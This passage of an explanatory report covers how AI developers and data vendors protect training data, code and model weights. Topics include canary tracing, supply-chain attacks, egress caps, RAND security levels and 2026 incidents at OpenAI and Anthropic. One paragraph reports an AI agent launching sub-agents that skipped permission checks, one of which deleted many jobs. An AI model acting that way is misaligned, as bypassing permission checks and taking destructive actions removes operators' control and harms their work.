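Even a model that returns only text can show that it was trained on a stolen dataset by reproducing a passage from it. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence if the passage is long and unpredictable, for example 50 tokens, and the prompt does not give it away. The same applies to a nine-digit canary. The chance that 1,000 prompts would produce the right number by coincidence is at most about 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. A model that has only faintly memorised the number won't produce it, so failing to extract it proves little.

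Canaries and watermarks can't help trace files that were stolen without them, so owners of any unmarked files in Mercor's archive in March 2026 would have to rely on extraction or dataset inference.

### Assets that are hard to mark

Owners can plant random strings in expert-written examples and office archives, which contain plenty of text that a model learns to predict. Test sets are even simpler to trace. An owner can randomly split 1,000 questions into two halves and store them separately. If thieves take one half and a rival's model later gets 90 percent of those questions right but only 70 percent of the others, luck cannot plausibly explain the gap. This test requires only the model's answers, and it might work even if the stolen questions were reworded.

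Grading rules are much harder to trace. In reinforcement learning, the grader reads the rules and the model in training usually receives only a score, so a canary in the rules would leave no trace in its weights. An owner could instead mark what the rules reward, by choosing at random between two equally good styles of answer and having the grader slightly prefer the chosen one. A model that wasn't trained with the rules would match ten such preferences by chance about once in 1,024 cases. But each preference would have to be strong enough for the model to learn and harmless enough for the owner's own model to keep, and none of the experiments described here tested whether a preference can be both.

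Training methods are even harder to trace. A rival that hears a method explained in a few sentences will write its own code, which won't contain any string the owner hid in the original. The rival's model may improve, but it would also improve if the rival had discovered the method independently, so the improvement wouldn't prove theft. The owner would have to rely on documents, messages and witnesses, or on luck, as when Valeo's staff spotted their own code during a video call.

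## Access controls and the state of security at AI companies in late 2026

An owner can seldom prove that a rival used a stolen training method, so it has good reason to prevent the theft. Most of the thieves relied on ordinary weaknesses, such as keys that worked for too long, unchecked updates and accounts with far more access than their users needed. Companies can fix many of these weaknesses cheaply. But the fixes protect large files much better than code or ideas, and in December 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably keep out a capable foreign government.

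### Keys and software updates

The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a notice published three months after the attack on LiteLLM, contains advice for companies that build software. Much of it would limit what a thief can do with one stolen key. The basic rule is least privilege, which lets each account reach only what its job requires. A security scanner never needs to publish a release, so LiteLLM could have run Trivy in an environment without the publishing credential.

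The FBI also prefers temporary credentials to permanent ones. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that its privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. An intruder relying on stolen hourly logins would have needed 144 of them to stay in Mercor's systems for six days. But malicious code on the machine that requests the logins can steal each new one, as with TeamPCP's worm. Anthropic therefore also rejects operations on sensitive systems that come from outside approved networks, even if the login is valid.

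To guard against poisoned updates, the FBI recommends identifying each ready-made step in GitHub's build system by the hash of its exact code. Many companies use a version label instead, which an attacker who takes over a project can move to malicious code. The FBI also suggests waiting a set period, such as seven days, before installing any new package. The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for about two and a half hours, those of Mistral's kits for about three hours, and the tampered coding extension in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. A seven-day wait would have blocked all of them if Cursor's users had also applied it to extensions.

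Waiting delays security fixes, which new versions often contain. A company needs a way to install urgent fixes early, and attackers may learn to disguise their code as one. The rule also depends on someone else installing new versions early and noticing problems. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack because it had installed the new version and its system crashed. Security companies that scan new packages automatically can do some of this checking, but malicious code that does nothing for its first eight days might get past both the scans and the waiting rule.

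The FBI wants companies to log every login, configuration change and published file, keep the logs in one place, and raise an alert when a build machine makes an unexpected connection. Someone still has to review the logs. Google logged Linwei Ding's uploads but took 19 months to discover them.

AI agents make access control harder because they can work with an employee's permissions. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, describes an employee outside the company's automated monitoring who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this. The company might never have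 known if the agent had copied files instead.

### Data at vendors and hosts

Most of the FBI's advice concerns software, but data vendors also need to keep their customers' data separate. A vendor can give each customer separate storage with its own keys, so that a thief who steals one key gets only that customer's data. This fails if one administrator's account can open every store, so the vendor also has to divide administrators' access rights. Developers could require both measures by contract.

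Developers can also have a vendor's experts work on the developers' own platforms, as Mercor says many of its customers do, but this gives many outsiders access. According to rud.is, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models, and could reach Claude Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it and said the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data.

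Hosts such as Fireworks AI are harder to secure, since a computer normally has to decrypt data to use it. Encrypting files on disk doesn't stop an intruder who can read a running machine's memory. Some recent processors and AI chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. The data's owner can get a signed statement from the chip showing which software is running, and withhold the decryption key if it isn't the agreed version. RAND recommended confidential computing for model weights in 2024.

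If Fireworks' customers had held the keys themselves under such an arrangement, an employee's login would probably have given the intruder only encrypted datasets. The arrangement would not have stopped data from leaking before it reached the protected chip. In Dragos's experiment, for example, some of the decoy keys that strangers took came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Flaws in the approved software would also remain, and someone with physical access to the machine might still be able to attack the chip or its memory.

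### What a limit on outgoing data protects

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the four terabytes that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor would take

4,000 GB ÷ 10 GB a day = 400 days

to remove. The five gigabytes of Mistral's code that TeamPCP advertised would take half a day.

| Material | Size | Time to remove at 10 GB a day |
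| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor's files, as Lapsus$ described them | 4 TB | 400 days |
| Weights of a model with a trillion of them, at one byte each | 1 TB | 100 days |
| Files stolen from the British Library | 600 GB | 60 days |
| Weights of a model with seven billion of them, at two bytes each | 14 GB | 34 hours |
| Mistral's code, as TeamPCP described it | 5 GB | 12 hours |
| 100,000 expert-written examples of 10 KB each | 1 GB | 2.4 hours |
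| A ten-page description of a training method | 50 KB | Less than a second |

Anthropic began using these limits in 2025. It wrote that they could "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage", in a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects such documents.

A cap on copying limits a thief to the cap multiplied by the time before somebody stops the theft. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, Mercor's intruder could have removed 60 gigabytes in six days, or 1.5 percent of what Lapsus$ claimed. Nearly all the interview videos would have been safe. But 60 gigabytes is enough for six million examples of ten kilobytes each, so a thief who knew where to look could have taken any expert-written examples that Mercor held. Caps therefore protect the weights of large models and bulky archives, but do little for code, training methods or a well-chosen set of text examples,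 and those examples may be the most valuable training data a vendor has.

A company has to apply the cap to the whole system, because if each account had its own allowance, a thief with ten stolen accounts would need 40 days to copy Mercor's files instead of 400. The cap also has to leave room for ordinary work. A vendor that sent a customer 67 interviews of 150 megabytes each would use up the day's 10 gigabytes. The vendor could exempt approved destinations, but a thief who got into one of them could then send files there without a limit. AI developers can cap transfers of model weights more easily because weights seldom need to leave the machines that store them.

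A cap on outbound data cannot stop distillation, because the company sells its model's answers. Anthropic attributed 16 million prompts to three Chinese developers. At 2,000 tokens per answer and about four bytes per token, the answers to those prompts would total about 128 gigabytes.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks protection by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop, and illustrates each level with an operation of a given size.

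| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Illustrative operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' hackers, in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
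| 5 | The same hackers, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Thieves' asking prices in 2026 reportedly reached $1 million only for Mercor's files. At these prices, selling one company's files would seldom cover the cost of an attack at the top of level 3. Supply-chain attacks get around this by spreading the cost over hundreds or thousands of victims. A government that wants the files for its own use doesn't need to recover the cost from a buyer.

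Anthropic introduced many of its present controls in May 2025 along with the model Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for certain access, and control over the software on employees' devices. "AI Safety Level 3" is Anthropic's own term, separate from RAND's scale. By February 2026 the company listed ten controls. It also accepted only hardware security keys and approved devices for logins, separated its networks by sensitivity, and blocked anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its own perimeter.

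Several of these controls would have helped against the thefts of the past few years. Someone acting alone cannot copy weights if a second employee must approve access. An approved list of programs can stop an infostealer from running, but it might not have stopped the poisoned extension that led to the theft from GitHub, because an extension can run inside an approved code editor. The ten controls mostly concern weights, and training data held by an outside vendor gets whatever protection the vendor has.

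Anthropic designed the programme to stop most non-government attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It was not designed to protect against state programmes that specifically target the company, or against about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's third level covers insiders, so this exclusion alone may leave Anthropic slightly short of that level.

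The list of ten controls was the same in August 2026. According to rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop state attackers who use newly discovered flaws. The public version of the report leaves out caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify which six. Anthropic also expected security to get harder because it was adding computing capacity at providers whose security varied, and because the AI models available to attackers were improving faster than defences. Its efforts against distillation and misuse also give rivals more reason to steal the weights, because they make the other routes harder.

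According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that all developers reach RAND's fourth security level and protect themselves against insiders, including the chief executive. This is more than Anthropic has managed on its own.

### The reviews in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third security level. The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The reviews also found weak protection for "other sensitive research", according to finanzen.at's summary of the article, *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026).

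The rating is credible. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic had described much the same limits in August. A developer at the third level can keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The Israeli news site ynet noted that the newspaper had reported no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

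OpenAI said that the security of its models was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic agreed that it needed to invest more in defending against states and called this a national security matter that required government help. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and put strict limits on the computers it uses for development, ynet reported.

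### OpenAI's code repository

RAND's scale measures how well a company protects its model weights, but the company's code can be much easier to reach. In early November, a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express described years of internal warnings at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

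Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board, and concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He showed it to some board members after a hacker stole information from OpenAI that year. Reuters reported that the stolen information included details of GPT-4.

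OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contained neither the weights nor critical details of its models. It said it had restricted access to sensitive research documents and now reviewed its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said the company had also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

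Three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI gained access to OpenAI's GitHub repository on 24 June, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. Reuters dated the break-in to July, but Deutscher's day-by-day account is more specific. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to exploit a flaw in an image-processing tool that OpenAI's user forum relied on. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum software had not adopted the fix. A configuration error in the employee login system then allowed the researchers to take over an employee's account, which gave them access to the code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report, and the researchers made the break-in public in September.

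Three people did most of this in two days, although finding the flaw may have taken longer. That is much closer to RAND's second security level than to its third, so OpenAI's rating for weights probably overstated how well it protected code at the time. OpenAI responded quickly, but in 14 hours a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day could still remove nearly six gigabytes, which is more than the entire advertised Mistral archive.

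How much a thief would have gained is unclear. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", which conflicts with the company's description. OpenAI may be defining "critical details" narrowly, as Mistral may have done with "core" repositories.

In late October the security start-up Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said that the data included some business contacts and basic user account records, but its reported statement did not address the Slack discussions. On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences.

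OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for critical flaws and offered up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional ones, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. TeamPCP and Lapsus$ wanted $95,000 for GitHub's code, so reporting a flaw may now pay a hacker more than using it to steal code for sale. But few findings will earn the maximum, and a hacker working for a government isn't choosing based on which option pays more.

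### The recorder in the conference room

Thieves can steal training methods by recording conversations as well as by copying files. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days. Executives and staff often discussed research and product plans in the room, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, and OpenAI dismissed him.

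Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' locations, and that an account linked to his spouse asked a chatbot how to build and hide a recorder. On 5 October, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended. According to Reuters, a court filing described his regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. If that is right, Alfozan may have had the prospect of a new job, as Ding did.

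The evidence that Alfozan was spying is thin so far. Prosecutors told the court in November that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. A week later they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings. An engineer may have such material for work, so possessing it doesn't prove theft. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at that point, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign of him improperly accessing or taking weights, source code or customer data.

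Egress limits and short-lived logins could not have stopped the recording of a meeting. Employees prevented a longer one by noticing the device.

### What security costs in research time

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Anthropic's six-week delay gives some idea of the stakes.

Suppose that stealing a developer's weights would give a rival everything the developer had gained from a four-month lead, or about 17 weeks. A six-week delay is worth it if the extra security lowers the chance of such a theft by at least

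6 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.35,

or 35 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks' work. But the same work also protects later models. If it protects three models in turn, each with a similar lead, a reduction of about 12 points for each would be enough.

This comparison is crude, because a theft helps a rival without slowing the owner, while a delay helps every competitor that doesn't pause. It also leaves out harm to people outside the company, such as the victims of an attack using a stolen model. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security, which is the best argument for making security a legal duty. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Mehta. California's law on frontier models, by contrast, mostly requires developers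 to describe how they protect model weights.

Security controls differ in how much they disrupt work. Fixed package versions, temporary credentials and a week's wait before installing updates slow researchers very little, and the damage at LiteLLM and Mercor was easily large enough to justify them. Developers can also set strict egress limits on machines that hold weights without disturbing most of their staff. The measures Rosen lists for stopping state attackers are more burdensome, and include isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see.

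Restrictions on employees' access are hardest to justify for training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps people combine ideas from different projects, so limiting employees to the code for their own projects would slow both companies down. It would also offer limited protection, because a rival can hire the people who wrote the code. Restrictions are easier to justify for weights and collections of training examples, which an engineer who changes jobs cannot memorize.
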